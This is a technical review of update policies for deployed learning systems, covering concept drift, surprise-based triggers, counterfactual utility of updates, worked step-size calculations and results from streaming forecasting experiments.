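# When a Deployed Learning System Should Update Itself: Fixed Rules, Surprise Triggers and Counterfactual Utility

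## What it means for an update to help

A deployed model is a machine-learning model in regular use, such as one a bank uses to score loan applications or a retailer uses to forecast sales. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that developers set by training the model on past data. Many models keep the same parameters while in service. Others keep learning from the data they process, and each lasting change to their parameters is an update. Updating can keep a model accurate when conditions change, but it can also fit the model to noise or erase something useful. Even a successful update takes computing time and checking. Researchers have studied the choice of whether to update mostly under the name "concept drift".

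Take a system that forecasts sales of one consumer product. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, a practitioner's article without experiments, describes such a forecaster: in its training data a 20 percent price cut multiplied sales by 2.5, then a competitor began discounting too, and the same cut now multiplies them by only 1.6. Shrink the forecaster to that one parameter, *w* = 2.5. A learning step moves the parameter part of the way towards what just happened:

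$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(\text{observed} - w)$$

The fraction η is the step size. With η = 0.1, one promotion at the new level moves *w* from 2.5 to 2.41, and after seven promotions *w* is about halfway to 1.6. With η = 1, *w* reaches 1.6 after one promotion, but a single unusual week would also move it all the way to that week's value. In a large neural network, one step moves millions or billions of parameters, each in the direction that would have reduced the latest error, and the step size again controls how far they move.

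### How the data change

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift as any change between two times in the joint distribution of inputs X and right answers Y, P<sub>t</sub>(X, Y) ≠ P<sub>u</sub>(X, Y). For the forecaster, X includes price, season and shop, and Y is the number of units sold. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split the joint distribution into P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X), how likely each answer is for a given input. Drift can come from a change in either part or both.

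Suppose the retailer opens shops in a colder region. The inputs change, but the right forecast for any given shop and week stays the same. Researchers call this virtual drift or covariate shift, and it often does no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift benign if it leaves the model's performance largely intact. In one of their examples, the data points become concentrated near a corner of a square while the boundary between the two classes stays fixed, so a model that separated the classes well before still does. But a shift can be harmful even when the right answers stay the same. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, describe "zoom-in" drift, where the data concentrate in a region that was rare during training. If the forecaster saw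 only a handful of cold-weather weeks, it learned to forecast them only roughly, and its errors will become noticeable once ten new northern shops open.

The fall of the promotion multiplier from 2.5 to 1.6 is real drift, meaning that the right answers for the same inputs have changed. Webb and colleagues give the example of a new tax law, after which the same taxpayer may no longer count as compliant. After such a change, the model's old parameters are wrong even for familiar inputs, so the model has to change to stay accurate.

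Some disturbances pass, such as a port strike that empties the shelves for a week and makes recorded sales collapse. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) treats such a change as an outlier or blip, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) cites a definition of drift that requires the new pattern to last beyond a single time point. Faulty data also belongs in this group. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a broken feed changes the observed inputs without changing the relation the model should learn, "so adapting to it is an error". But a strike, a broken feed and a new competitor can all look alike on the first day. Katz proposes waiting for evidence to build up, since the signal of a short-lived shift fades by itself, but waiting delays a needed update if the shift turns out to be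 real.

Drift also varies in pace. In abrupt drift, a new pattern replaces the old one all at once, as when the competitor opens next door. In gradual drift, the two patterns coexist while the new one slowly takes over. In recurring drift, a pattern from the model's earlier data returns, as Christmas shopping does each year.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to freeze the model. At the other extreme, a fixed update rule applies the same learning step to every observation, or retrains every Monday, regardless of the effect. Bayram and colleagues call this constant updating blind adaptation. It can be very wasteful. In *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015) describe a chemical plant whose sensors may report every second while the process changes perhaps once a year. A model that learns from every reading would then make about 30 million updates between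 real changes.

A trigger is a test run before learning, so that the system updates only when some signal crosses a threshold. A gate is a test run after the system has computed a candidate update, which it keeps only if the update passes. The two are easy to combine, as in Sadeghian and colleagues' system. It retrains only after a drift alarm, and only if it has enough labelled data and its performance has measurably fallen. It then puts the new model through a two-stage trial and may go back to the old one.

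No gate is perfect, and *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) works out how good one has to be. The proposals there change an agent's stored skills and not a model's parameters, but the arithmetic carries over. Let a share π of candidates be beneficial, with mean gain G, while the rest do mean damage L. If the gate accepts a share α of the beneficial candidates and β of the harmful ones, the average change in service is positive exactly when

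$$\pi \alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L$$

Suppose 30 percent of candidate updates improve performance by 2 points each and the rest reduce it by 3 points each. Accepting every update loses 1.5 points per candidate on average. A gate that passes 80 percent of the helpful updates and 10 percent of the harmful ones gains 0.27 points per candidate instead. Adding another test to the gate helps only if it lowers that 10 percent by rejecting harmful updates that the existing tests pass.

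### What a trigger can measure

Some triggers use only the inputs and fire when recent inputs differ enough from older ones. They don't require the right answers, so they can fire the same day, but as Bayram and colleagues note, they raise false alarms because many changes in the inputs don't affect performance. They can also miss changes that do hurt performance. When the competitor arrives, prices, seasons and shops may look exactly as before, so a test on the inputs finds nothing.

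Other triggers track the model's error. The Drift Detection Method, one of the best known, monitors the error rate and records its lowest value. For example, if a forecast counts as an error when it misses by more than a set margin, and the error rate reaches its low of 10 percent after 900 forecasts, the standard error is 1 percentage point. The method then issues a warning when the current rate plus its standard error reaches 12 percent, and declares drift at 13 percent. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the system starts building a new model at the warning and switches to it when drift is declared. Podkopaev and Ramdas have a stricter version, which raises an alarm only when the data show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the error has risen by more than a set tolerance. Their test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, however long the monitoring runs.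 All these methods need the correct answers soon after the forecasts are made.

Surprise is closely related to error and measures how low a probability the model had assigned to the outcome that occurred. *Black-Mamba* (2026), a forecasting system, accumulates surprise over time and gradually discounts old evidence, so one odd observation does not necessarily trigger an update. Its designers tune the trigger on a validation period and acknowledge that the deployed system inherits that period's peculiarities. Triggers can also combine several signals. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) intervenes only when drift coincides with measured degradation. It reserves retraining for severe shifts, on the view that moderate ones may only distort the model's probabilities, which recalibration can correct with fewer resources.

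Neither error nor surprise measures how much an update would improve a system. Suppose a model forecasts umbrella sales in a town, and the weather turns erratic, making sales erratic too. The model's error doubles, but it already predicts the right average, and no change to its parameters would improve its forecasts because nobody can foresee the weather. An error trigger would therefore start an update that achieves nothing. Now suppose that half the customers move to standing orders. Sales become steadier and the model's error falls from 10 to 8 percent, so the trigger doesn't fire, even though refitting the model to the standing orders would have reduced the error to 4 percent.

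A third family of triggers therefore tries to estimate the gain itself. Katz contrasts the two questions as "Is this surprising?" and "Is acting worth it?". The usual device is a shadow model, a lightweight model that trains on recent data and runs alongside the deployed one without serving anybody. If both do badly, the fault probably lies in the data or the features, and retraining will not cure it. If the shadow does clearly better, there is something to gain. Katz then weighs the probability of a real shift against the costs, and retrains when

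$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of staying stale}}$$

In the article's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day. If a shift would leave the model stale for ten days, retraining is justified if the probability of a shift is at least 20 percent.

Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, tested such triggers in a synthetic simulation with an exact shadow model, which is about as good as a shadow can be. One policy retrained whenever it estimated that waiting another period would lose more than retraining would cost. It beat the best-tuned calendar in 67 of 72 drifting scenarios, with total costs about 20 percent lower on average. But it beat a simpler trigger, based on a running sum of the score gap between the shadow and deployed models, in only 6 of the 72. In that setting, at least, most of the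 benefit came from comparing the two models, and modelling the expected loss in more detail added nothing.

### Counterfactual utility

An update helps if the system does better with it than it would have done without it, by more than the update costs. Over a horizon of H cases after an update at time *t*, counterfactual utility is

$$U_t(H) = \sum_{k=1}^{H}\left[A^{\text{with}}_{t+k} - A^{\text{without}}_{t+k}\right] - C$$

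Here A is performance on each case, for instance 1 for an acceptable forecast and 0 for a miss, and C is the penalty for updating, in the same units.

Suppose the forecaster gets 90 percent of its forecasts right in March. It updates on the first of April, just as the competitor arrives, and gets 85 percent right that month. Without the update, accuracy would have fallen to 78 percent. The update therefore produced 70 extra correct forecasts per 1,000. If it cost as much as 20 correct forecasts are worth, its counterfactual utility over 1,000 forecasts is +50. A manager who only compared April with March would wrongly conclude that the update did harm. It is just as easy to mistake a harmful update for a helpful one. If accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent after an update in a quiet month, but would have reached 94 percent with the old model, the update did harm.

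The figure of 78 percent is hard to obtain because normally only one of the two branches happens. A retailer that has switched models sees the new model's forecasts but not the ones the old model would have made. Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate the missing branch by running the old model in parallel until the next update and adding up the difference in loss on the same data. This is the simplest of several methods, and it works best when the forecasts do not influence the outcomes. If the forecasts determine how much stock the retailer orders, and empty shelves cap sales, then both models are evaluated on sales data that the new model has affected.

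Žliobaitė and colleagues divide the gain by the cost to get a return on investment, whereas the formula above subtracts the cost from the gain. The two methods can rank updates differently. A gain of 10 at a cost of 1 has twice the return of a gain of 100 at a cost of 20, but a net gain of 9 rather than 80. Sadeghian and colleagues also subtract. They count correct predictions over a whole stream and deduct a cost for every retraining, alert and return to an old model.

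The no-update baseline also needs a definition. Žliobaitė and colleagues compare a single update with the previous model, and a whole update policy with a model that never updates. If one bad update drops accuracy from 90 to 80 percent and the next restores it, the second update gains 10 points over the previous model, but the policy gains nothing over the model that never updates, even though the system updated twice.

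An update can also be better than the alternative without being good enough to use. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), a system for adapting medical imaging models to new hospitals, cut harmful replacements from 13 to 9 in 52 decisions by comparing each candidate with the unchanged model instead of picking the highest scorer on a small labelled set. In a separate test on prostate images, the best update raised the model's score from 0.479 to 0.508, where guessing scores 0.5. Despite this gain, a hospital with any sensible minimum score would still refuse to use the updated model.

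### Effects that arrive late

The choice of horizon matters because an update can help at first and do harm much later. One cause is forgetting, in which the model loses something it had learned. A forecaster that updates all summer may fit July better and better while it loses the Christmas pattern, and every one of those updates will look like a success if the horizon ends in September. Cossu and colleagues add that forgetting is sometimes right, because a model should not preserve both an old pattern and a new one that contradicts it, as with the promotion multiplier.

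Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to keep learning. After many updates, a neural network may learn a new pattern more slowly than a fresh network would from the same data, partly because some of its units have stopped responding to any input and so no longer change. Its current forecasts may still be excellent, and the damage stays hidden until the next drift. Katz's rule compares the cost of retraining with the expected loss over one more period, so it doesn't account for this decline. Katz notes that including the value of later choices can change the threshold.

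## Theory: fixed step sizes, moving targets and surprise

The sales forecaster has a single parameter, so we can work out exactly when a learning step helps. Suppose the true promotion multiplier drifts a little every week. Weather and luck also affect each promotion, so a single observation gives only a rough estimate of the multiplier. A large step copies this noise into the parameter, while a small one lets the parameter lag behind the true multiplier.

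### Worked calculation: following a moving target

Let θ<sub>t</sub> be the true value at time *t* and *w*<sub>t</sub> the estimate. Each observation is *y*<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> + *n*<sub>t</sub>, where the noise *n*<sub>t</sub> has mean zero and variance *s*². Between observations the target moves by a random amount *v*<sub>t</sub> with mean zero and variance *q*. The noises and moves are all independent, so the target follows a random walk. The estimator applies the forecaster's learning step, *w*<sub>t+1</sub> = *w*<sub>t</sub> + *a*(*y*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>), with a fixed step size *a* between 0 and 1. Widrow and Hoff published this rule in 1960 as "least mean squares".

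Write *e*<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub> for the error. Subtracting the new estimate from the new target gives

$$e_{t+1} = (1-a)\,e_t - a\,n_t + v_t$$

A share 1 − *a* of the old error survives, a share *a* of the noise enters the estimate, and the target's latest move comes on top. The three parts are independent, so their variances add. Once the error has settled, its variance *P* is the same before and after a step:

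$$P = (1-a)^2P + a^2s^2 + q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{a^2s^2+q}{a(2-a)}$$

In this example, *s*² = 1 and *q* = 0.01, so the target typically moves by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The last column of the table shows the same estimator on a target that never moves.

| Step size *a* | Steady error, *q* = 0.01 | Steady error, *q* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.508 | 0.005 |
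| 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1.010 | 1.000 |

Setting the derivative of *P* to zero gives *a*²*s*² + *aq* − *q* = 0, so the best step is about 0.095. With a step of 0.01, nearly all the error is lag, while with 0.5 it is nearly all copied noise.

If an estimate starts out exactly right and is then frozen, its expected squared error grows by 0.01 per case. It stays below 0.347, the steady error of the estimator with *a* = 0.5, for 34 cases. If that estimator also starts out exact, the frozen one has the lower total error over any horizon up to 67 cases. Even the best fixed step does worse than freezing for the first eight cases after an exact start.

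If a target never moves and the estimate is already exact, updating with any constant step size only adds noise. The error rises to *as*²/(2 − *a*) and stays there as long as the updating continues, and stopping the updates then doesn't restore the exact value. A shrinking step avoids this lasting error. If the *n*th step has size 1/*n*, the estimate is the average of all observations so far, and its error falls towards zero as *s*²/*n*. But if the target wanders, the steps eventually become too small to follow it.

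In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) analyse nearly the same problem, with a target that drifts but tends back towards zero. They too find that the best step size is smaller when the target moves more slowly. They also limit how much information the estimator can store, and prove that the best step size does not depend on that limit.

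### Worked calculation: what one update gains

The steady error describes a whole policy. To judge a single update, suppose the estimate is off by *e* and the next observation misses the forecast by *r* = *e* + *n*. The update moves the estimate by *ar*. On the following case, the squared error would have been *e*² without the update and is (*e* − *ar*)² with it, so the gain is

$$e^2-(e-ar)^2 = 2a\,er - a^2r^2$$

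The target's next move has mean zero, so it does not change the expected difference between the branches.

Nobody can observe *e* directly. But if *e* and *n* both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the best guess of *e* after seeing *r* is *kr*, where *k* = *P*/(*P* + *s*²). Here *P* is the current variance of *e*, whether or not it has settled. So *k* is the share of the forecast error's variance that is due to the model being wrong, and the rest is noise. Putting *kr* in place of *e* gives

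$$\text{expected gain} = a\,r^2\,(2k-a)$$

In this setting surprise, the negative log probability of the observation, equals a constant plus *r*²/(2(*P* + *s*²)). Surprise therefore sets the size of the effect but not its sign, which depends only on whether 2*k* exceeds *a*.

Suppose two forecasters with *a* = 0.095 and *s*² = 1 both miss by 3. The first has a nearly perfect model, with *P* = 0.01 and *k* ≈ 0.01, and its update has an expected loss of 0.064. The second has drifted, with *P* = 0.5 and *k* = 1/3, and its update has an expected gain of 0.489. If both had missed by 1, the first would have an expected loss of 0.007 and the second an expected gain of 0.054. The umbrella seller in erratic weather is like the first forecaster, so a bigger miss makes the update more harmful.

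Surprise has a legitimate use when each update carries a penalty *C*. If neither branch updates again, the expected gain repeats on each of the next *H* cases, so the expected counterfactual utility is *H a r*²(2*k* − *a*) − *C*. For the second forecaster, with *H* = 100 and *C* = 10, this is positive after any miss larger than about 1.36. An error trigger with that threshold would be right, but only because *k* is known to be large enough.

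A policy can still be poor when each update has a positive gain. Once the error has settled, each update must remove on average as much error as drift adds, which is *q*. The average update therefore gains 0.01 over skipping it whether *a* is 0.095 or 0.5, although the error is more than three times as large when *a* is 0.5. A gate that compares each new model only with its predecessor would not show that the larger step is worse. To detect this, an operator would have to run a second copy of the system with a different step size.

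The order of the errors gives an estimate of *k*. The current error is *e* + *n* and the next one contains (1 − *a*)*e* − *an*, so their product averages (1 − *a*)*P* − *as*². Divided by the average squared error, this is *k* − *a*. For a model that has been frozen for a while, *a* is zero and the ratio is roughly *k* itself. Repeated misses on the same side show that updating could improve the forecaster, whereas errors of the same size that fall on either side at random are noise. The estimate assumes that the noise is independent from case to case, which fails when, for example, a port strike lasting several weeks causes a run of misses on one side.

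Step-size adaptation uses the same information. Kumar and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the latest error by a running trace of earlier errors and enlarges the step when the two have the same sign. In their simulation, a version adjusted for limited storage converged on the best step size. However, the adjustment requires knowing how fast the target drifts, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge. They leave a practical version to future research.

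### Worked calculation: jump or outlier

So far we have assumed that errors are normally distributed. We now assume that a large prediction error *r* has one of two causes, and we ignore ordinary noise because it is small compared with *r*. With probability *p*, the target has permanently shifted by *r*, as when a competitor opens next door. Otherwise, the observation is an outlier and the old estimate is still correct.

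After a jump, the update cuts the squared error from *r*² to (1 − *a*)²*r*², a gain of *a*(2 − *a*)*r*². After an outlier, it moves a correct estimate by *ar* and loses *a*²*r*². The expected gain is

$$p\,a(2-a)r^2-(1-p)\,a^2r^2 = a\,r^2\,(2p-a)$$

Updating helps when the probability of a jump exceeds half the step size, *a*/2. With a step of 0.1, that probability only has to exceed 5 percent. With a full reset to the new observation (*a* = 1), it has to exceed 50 percent. The case for a careful test before learning is therefore much stronger for systems that retrain completely than for systems that take small steps.

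A larger miss can be weaker evidence of a jump. Suppose jumps and outliers are equally common, but jumps have a standard deviation of 3 and outliers, which include broken sensors and misplaced decimal points, have one of 10. The probability of a jump is then 68 percent after a miss of 3 but only 2 percent after a miss of 10. With a step of 0.1, the system should learn from the miss of 3 and ignore the miss of 10, but a trigger with a threshold of 5 would do the opposite.

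The next observation usually shows whether the jump was real, but waiting for it means one more bad forecast if it was. If a mistaken full reset would stay in place for the whole horizon, waiting is better whenever *H* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). Even at 90 percent confidence in a jump, waiting is better if the horizon is longer than nine cases. There is much less reason to wait if the system can restore the old estimate after one bad forecast. It should then reset at once when *p* is above one half.

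### The strongest case for surprise

Fixed steps do worst when the target stays still for long periods and then changes abruptly. The formula for the steady error uses only the variance of the target's moves, so it also covers a target that jumps on average once in 10,000 cases, with a jump variance of 100. Multiplying the jump rate by this variance again gives *q* = 0.01, so the best fixed step again leaves an error of 0.105. A learner that knew when each jump happened could discard all older data and average the observations since, giving an error of 1/*n* after *n* observations. Its average error over time would be about 0.011, roughly a tenth of the best fixed step's, and most of that would come from the one unavoidable miss after each jump.

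No real learner is told when the jumps happen, but it can infer them if they are large enough. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, show how to do this exactly. Their example is a friend who walks from her office to a coffee shop every day and starts arriving earlier after a new bridge opens. In their model, the average arrival time changes from one day to the next with probability *p*<sub>c</sub> and otherwise stays the same. When it changes, the new value comes from a fixed distribution, the prior, regardless of the old value.

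When the friend arrives at time *y*, the learner computes two probabilities. One is the probability of *y* under its current belief, *P*(*y*; π<sub>t</sub>), which reflects everything it has seen. The other is the probability of *y* under the prior, *P*(*y*; π<sub>0</sub>), as if it knew nothing. The Bayes Factor Surprise is their ratio:

$$S = \frac{P(y;\,\pi_0)}{P(y;\,\pi_t)}$$

The learner then turns this ratio into an adaptation rate between 0 and 1:

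$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1+mS}, \qquad m=\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Multiplying out shows that γ is the probability, given the new observation, that a change has just occurred. It plays the part of *p* in the jump calculation. The learner computes one belief that combines the new observation with all the old ones, and another that starts again from the prior and uses only the new observation. Its new belief is a mixture of the two:

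$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{integrate}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{reset}}$$

The value of γ rises sharply with the size of the miss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the friend usually arrives at six, give or take 10 minutes, the prior is centred on six with a spread of 100 minutes, and a change happens on one day in a hundred. If she is 10 minutes early, γ is 0.2 percent. At 30 minutes it is 8 percent, at 40 minutes 74 percent, and at 50 minutes 99.6 percent. In the earlier example of rare, large jumps, more than half of the jumps produce a miss of over six noise standard deviations, and for misses that large the same formula puts the probability of a jump above 99 percent. A learner of this kind can therefore come much closer to the error of 0.011 than any fixed step can.

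Liakoni and colleagues prove that the mixture is exact for their model. Computing it takes a lot of computation because the belief grows more complicated with every observation, so they derive three approximations. The simplest averages the logarithms of the two beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves, and uses a value of *m* tuned to each environment. Only simulations show that its result is close to the exact belief. In simulations of two tasks modelled on published learning experiments, the surprise-based algorithms estimated the hidden parameters better than other approximate methods, and about as well as some that need more computation.

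These results don't support a system that learns only when surprised. In the exact rule, a small γ means the learner adds the observation to what it already knows, and these unsurprising observations bring its error down to 1/*n*. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and a system resets to the new observation after each jump, then learns nothing until the next one. Its estimate depends on a single noisy observation, so its error stays near 1, almost ten times that of the best fixed step. Designers of surprise gates for neural networks face the same problem when they decide what to do with ordinary data.

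The rule also depends on its model of change, which assumes that nothing drifts between jumps and that the change probability, the prior and the noise distribution are known. The model has no category for outliers. If the friend turns up 50 minutes late because of a burst pipe, the learner assigns a 99.6 percent probability to a change in her routine and gives months of earlier data almost no weight. If her commute becomes more erratic and the spread triples from 10 to 30 minutes, about 18 percent of arrivals will be more than 40 minutes early or late. The first of these will probably trigger a reset, although her average arrival time has not changed. Adding outliers and changing noise levels to the model would fix both failures, but the learner would then need the frequency of each, which is hard to estimate for rare events because there is little data.

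Other definitions of surprise try to avoid such detailed assumptions. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) distinguishes unlikely events from unexpected ones. Finding a free parking space next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate is very unlikely, but it doesn't surprise someone who had no expectation about the car. The paper's measure compares the learner's current belief with what a naive observer would conclude from the new observation alone, so it grows with the learner's commitment to that belief. Suppose two colleagues each give a candidate for chief executive a one-in-four chance, but only one of them strongly expected a particular rival to win. That colleague is more surprised when the candidate wins. The learner can compute this measure before changing any parameter, as a trigger requires, and without estimating how often the world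 changes.

The learning rule that Faraji and colleagues build on it changes the model so that the same observation would be less surprising if it came again soon. That is a good aim after a jump, but an outlier does not come again, and changing the model to make it less surprising can worsen forecasts of everything else.

### Never ceasing to learn

A different argument holds that systems in a changing world should never stop learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, receives rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The paper starts from a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis, such as every possible setting of a neural network's parameters. A learning agent switches between members of the basis in response to experience. It stops learning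 if, from some point on, it always behaves like one member. A continual learning agent never stops in this way, and a problem calls for continual learning if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

The experiment used ten small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step there was a 0.1 percent chance that the world would switch to another, and the agent was not told. One agent learned with a constant step size of 0.1, and the other with a step size that shrank to zero. The agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs, an unsurprising result according to the paper.

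The shrinking step size in effect stops learning permanently. Abel and colleagues did not test an agent that masters a world, pauses, and resumes learning when its rewards fall. The world switched about every 1,000 steps on average, so such an agent might have done as well or better, and the definition would still count it as one that never stops learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates the idea to say that an agent stops learning only if it permanently adopts one of the fixed behaviours, so a pause of any finite length is allowed. An agent that switched behaviour at random for ever would also meet the definition, so meeting it does not guarantee good performance. The definition also depends on the chosen basis, so the same agent can be a continual learner relative to one basis but not another. Abel and colleagues defend this dependence by arguing that, in practice, the choice of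 network and the available computing power leave designers little freedom over the basis.

Kumar and colleagues give another reason to keep learning, which applies even if the world never changes. An agent with limited memory and computing power cannot hold everything that might be useful, so it may do better by repeatedly replacing what it holds. For example, a forecaster with room for only one region's details might serve a chain that runs its promotions in the north in summer and in the south in winter. The forecaster should relearn the details twice a year, even though the right forecasts for each region never change. Kumar and colleagues' objective is to maximize average reward over an unlimited future within a computing budget. The budget also discourages needless updates, because they take computing away from other work.

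Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the argument to deployed systems. They define "measurable deployment" as a setting in which an agent cannot reach the best possible behaviour with its capacity and resources, but still receives a reward signal that measures its performance. In that setting, they argue, the best agents never stop adapting, because the world changes on its own, the agent's actions change it further, operators revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. They exempt problems that a fixed policy can solve, such as checkers, which a program already plays perfectly. They also exempt systems without a trustworthy reward signal, which excludes models that must adapt from unlabelled data.

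Their experiment, the Rusting Pendulum, modifies a standard test problem in which an agent applies torque to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there. In the modified version, friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of elapsed time, as if the joint were rusting. One agent learns throughout a run of 250,000 steps with a constant step size of 0.1. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers save a copy of its policy and run it without further learning. Across 30 independent runs, the frozen copies got worse as friction increased, because they had never learned the larger torques that a stiff hinge requires. The agent that kept learning stayed close to the best achievable performance.

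On the ordinary pendulum, without rust, the frozen copies did as well as the learning agent once it had mastered the task. Further updates brought no visible benefit, so any penalty for updating would have made their counterfactual utility negative. Across the two pendulums, further updates helped only when friction was changing. This doesn't show that an agent should update at every step, because the experiment didn't include an agent that retrains on a schedule or when its reward drops. The paper adds that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

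Behdin and colleagues largely accept this distinction. They concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule, and that retraining can count as continual learning if the system triggers it itself. They object to leaving the decision to human operators, who may notice a problem late or, in unfamiliar domains, not know what good performance looks like. They want an agent that decides when and how to update, but the definition of continual learning doesn't give it a way to make that decision.

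The paper also answers the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. It argues that a fixed policy gets worse as conditions change unless humans intervene, which has risks of its own. That is a good reason not to freeze a system for ever, but it doesn't show that unchecked updates are safer than checked ones. The paper itself advises operators to keep validating the system while it learns and to have a fallback policy ready.

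### How much of the past to keep

A system that keeps learning must also choose which data to learn from. Much continual learning research has aimed to preserve everything a model has learned, and measures success by accuracy on old tasks. Kumar and colleagues count forgetting as an error only if the lost information would have helped with future cases and does not reappear in later observations.

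*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares two extreme policies on sequences of tasks. One agent keeps its parameters and trains on data from all tasks so far. The other resets its parameters at the start of each task and trains only on the current one. Both make the same number of updates. The first agent usually performs better early in a task, but if old and new tasks conflict, its final solution is a compromise between them. The second agent performs badly at first but can end up performing better than the first.

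The length of a task therefore determines which policy has the lower total error. Suppose the agent that restarts makes 150 extra errors while it relearns, and the agent that retains everything makes 5 extra errors per 100 cases for as long as the task lasts. They break even after 3,000 cases. Lanzillota and colleagues call this point the critical task duration, and it exists only if retention keeps causing extra errors throughout the task.

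The retaining agent did better in some of their experiments and worse in others. On CLEAR, a collection of photographs whose ten classes change gradually between 2004 and 2014, it had an average accuracy of 68 percent over its lifetime, compared with 47 percent for the restarting agent. Quadrupling the training time per task cut this lead from about 22 points to 10. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, the retaining agent scored 43 percent and the restarting agent 47 percent. The retaining agent also did worse on ten robot manipulation tasks, with a success rate of 27 percent compared with 51 percent, though individual results varied widely.

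A policy between the extremes can do better than both. In the paper's simplified model, if each task's solution takes a random step away from the last, the best policy is to train on a limited window of recent tasks. The longer each task lasts, the shorter the best window. It covered 173 tasks with one training step per task, 17 with 10 steps, 2 with 100 steps, and only the current task with 1,000 steps. If the solutions stay within a bounded region, the best policy is instead to train on all tasks so far, and if they move steadily in one direction, it is to train on only the latest. The single-parameter estimator also relies mostly on recent data, because a constant step *a* gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1/*a* observations, or about ten at the best step of 0.095.

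Lanzillota and colleagues claim that full retention is not always the best target, not that it does harm. Their measure counts only performance on the cases that arrive, and they accept that retention remains the right standard where an operator needs old abilities for other reasons. Their experiments leave out the common practice of fine-tuning, in which a model keeps its old parameters but trains only on new data. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit on CLEAR came from the old photographs and how much from not starting from scratch.

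## Experiments on data streams: surprise gates and drift alarms

Operators of real systems rarely know enough about noise and change to apply the exact rule for learning from surprise. Experimenters have therefore built simpler triggers, which some designers call surprise gates, from quantities that a running system can compute, such as a total of its recent errors.

### Adding up surprise

*Black-Mamba* describes a forecaster that reacts to accumulated surprise. After each forecast, the system computes a surprise score *s*<sub>t</sub> from the error and adds it to a running total *u*, which shrinks a little at every step:

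$$u_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + s_t$$

If the total reaches a threshold τ, the system takes one learning step and reduces the total. Otherwise it does not change its parameters. In the experiments λ was 0.97, so a surprise counts for half as much after 23 steps.

Suppose that *s* measures surprise relative to its normal level, so that it averages zero while nothing changes, and that noise never pushes it beyond 1 in either direction. The paper proves that the chance of a false trigger at any given step is then at most

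$$\exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2(1-\lambda^2)}{2}\right)$$

For τ = 12.5 this is just under 1 percent. A corrupted reading with a score of 10 does not reach that threshold by itself, and its effect fades. But if drift raises the average score to 0.5, the total approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.97), or about 16.7, and crosses the threshold after 46 steps. Weaker drift, with an average score of 0.3, raises the total only to 10, so it triggers an update only when noise pushes the total over the threshold.

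The 1 percent limit holds for each step separately, so noise can still set off many updates in a long stream. The total also grows if the data simply become more erratic, like the umbrella sales.

The experiments compared three versions of one forecaster, all built on the same pretrained network. The frozen version never updates. The continuous version adjusts a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, after every observation. The triggered version has the same adapter but adjusts it only when the total reaches the threshold. The last two differ only in their update policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of the trigger.

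The researchers generated seven artificial streams, each with about 450,000 forecasts. Three contain gradual drift, recurring seasonal patterns, or long plateaus separated by changes. Three more are noisy versions of these, and the seventh is a stress test. The table gives each version's mean squared error and the number of updates the triggered version made, as a share of the continuous version's total.

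| Stream | Frozen | Triggered | Continuous | Share of updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | 1.945 | 0.519 | 0.517 | 53% |
| Gradual, noisy | 1.668 | 0.768 | 0.765 | 49% |
| Recurring | 0.476 | 0.365 | 0.362 | 41% |
| Recurring, noisy | 0.616 | 0.536 | 0.534 | 39% |
| Plateaus | 1.912 | 0.564 | 0.562 | 57% |
| Plateaus, noisy | 1.715 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 48% |
| Stress test | 1.283 | 1.033 | 1.034 | 78% |

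Across all seven streams, the triggered version made 52 percent as many updates as the continuous version. It kept 98.9 percent of the continuous version's error reduction over the frozen model on the six streams for which the paper calculates this figure.

The experiments did not include a policy that learns from every second observation regardless of surprise, which is the comparison needed to judge these figures. In the single-parameter example with the best fixed step, such a policy has an average squared forecast error of about 1.155, noise included, compared with 1.105 for learning from every observation. An estimate that was exact 100 cases ago and has not changed since has an error of 2. So in that example, skipping every second update keeps about 94 percent of the error reduction that full updating achieves over the unchanged estimate.

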